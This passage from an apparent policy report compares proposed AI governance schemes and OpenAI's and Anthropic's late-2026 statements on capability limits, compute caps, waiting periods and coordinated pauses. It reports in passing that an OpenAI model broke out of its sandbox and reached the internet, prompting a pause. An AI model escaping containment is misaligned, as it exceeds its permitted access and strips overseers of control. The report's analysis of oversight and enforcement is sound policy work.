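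Of these designs, coordinated pausing comes closest to turning one engineer's warning into action across the field. If OpenAI had belonged to such a scheme in May 2026, a recognised failure in one test could have led Anthropic and Google to examine their own agents within days. But the message board was an odd observation, not a failed test, so somebody would first have had to write a test for it. A joint pause would also carry much more antitrust risk than a shared warning.

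The four designs leave different openings for a company that cheats.

| Design | What triggers it | Who checks | What a cheat gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | A model reaches the agreed score | Nobody named so far | A stronger model than its rivals may build, for as long as the false score survives |
| Compute cap | Nothing, since it always applies | An outside auditor with the company's logs | Extra research in proportion to the computing power it hides |
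| Waiting period | A new frontier model is ready | Anthropic itself, perhaps with its outside evaluators | Up to 14 days' head start with each model |
| Coordinated pausing | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Each developer, or an auditor they share | The whole length of its rivals' pause |

The designs can support each other. Dean and Larsen suggest that the logs from their scheme could also verify a waiting period, because they would record which model started each research job. Kaplan likewise thinks his measures could work alongside Amodei's proposal.

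### OpenAI's essay of 30 November

Hours after Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked developers to agree to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

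Altman and Brockman support perplexity as a shared measure and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, a concern that Korbak and colleagues raised in July 2025. But as Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman didn't say where the threshold should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

They also cited OpenAI's own conduct as evidence, writing that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". An earlier pause, after the Hugging Face break-in, had ended in August. Landymore also reports a pause in September, made because a model had broken out of its sandbox and reached the internet. The two articles agree on the month and the cause, but both rely on OpenAI's account, and the company is the only source for the cost. By late November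 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 and had an even better pretrained model in-house, so the pause did not hold it back for long. OpenAI also paused only after a model had escaped, whereas a common limit is supposed to take effect beforehand.

### What binds whom

None of these arrangements binds rival developers. The common limit, the compute cap and coordinated pausing are proposals. Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay are its own promises, which it can change. OpenAI's September pause was its own decision, and its statement about superintelligence describes what it would prefer to do.

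Altman argued that discussing perplexity would further the goals of a White House accord. He wrote that companies had agreed in the accord to establish standards and best practices for safety. This is the closest example here to a joint undertaking, but the companies had agreed to establish standards without yet agreeing on what they would be. In September, Altman had also urged the UN Security Council to have countries adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

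A law could bind all developers. According to Ortutay, Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a rule that blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Pachocki has likewise called for developers' own frameworks to become "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. The two companies are closer on mandatory safeguards than in their argument about perplexity.

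Until such a law exists, a company can make its own promises harder to break. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies put their compute disclosures into the safety frameworks they must publish under California's SB 53, and later into financial reports, where a false statement could bring serious liability. Anthropic has been a public company since 19 November, so it could do both now. If it also wrote the 14-day wait into its framework, California could penalise it for starting early, but OpenAI could still use a new model on the first day.
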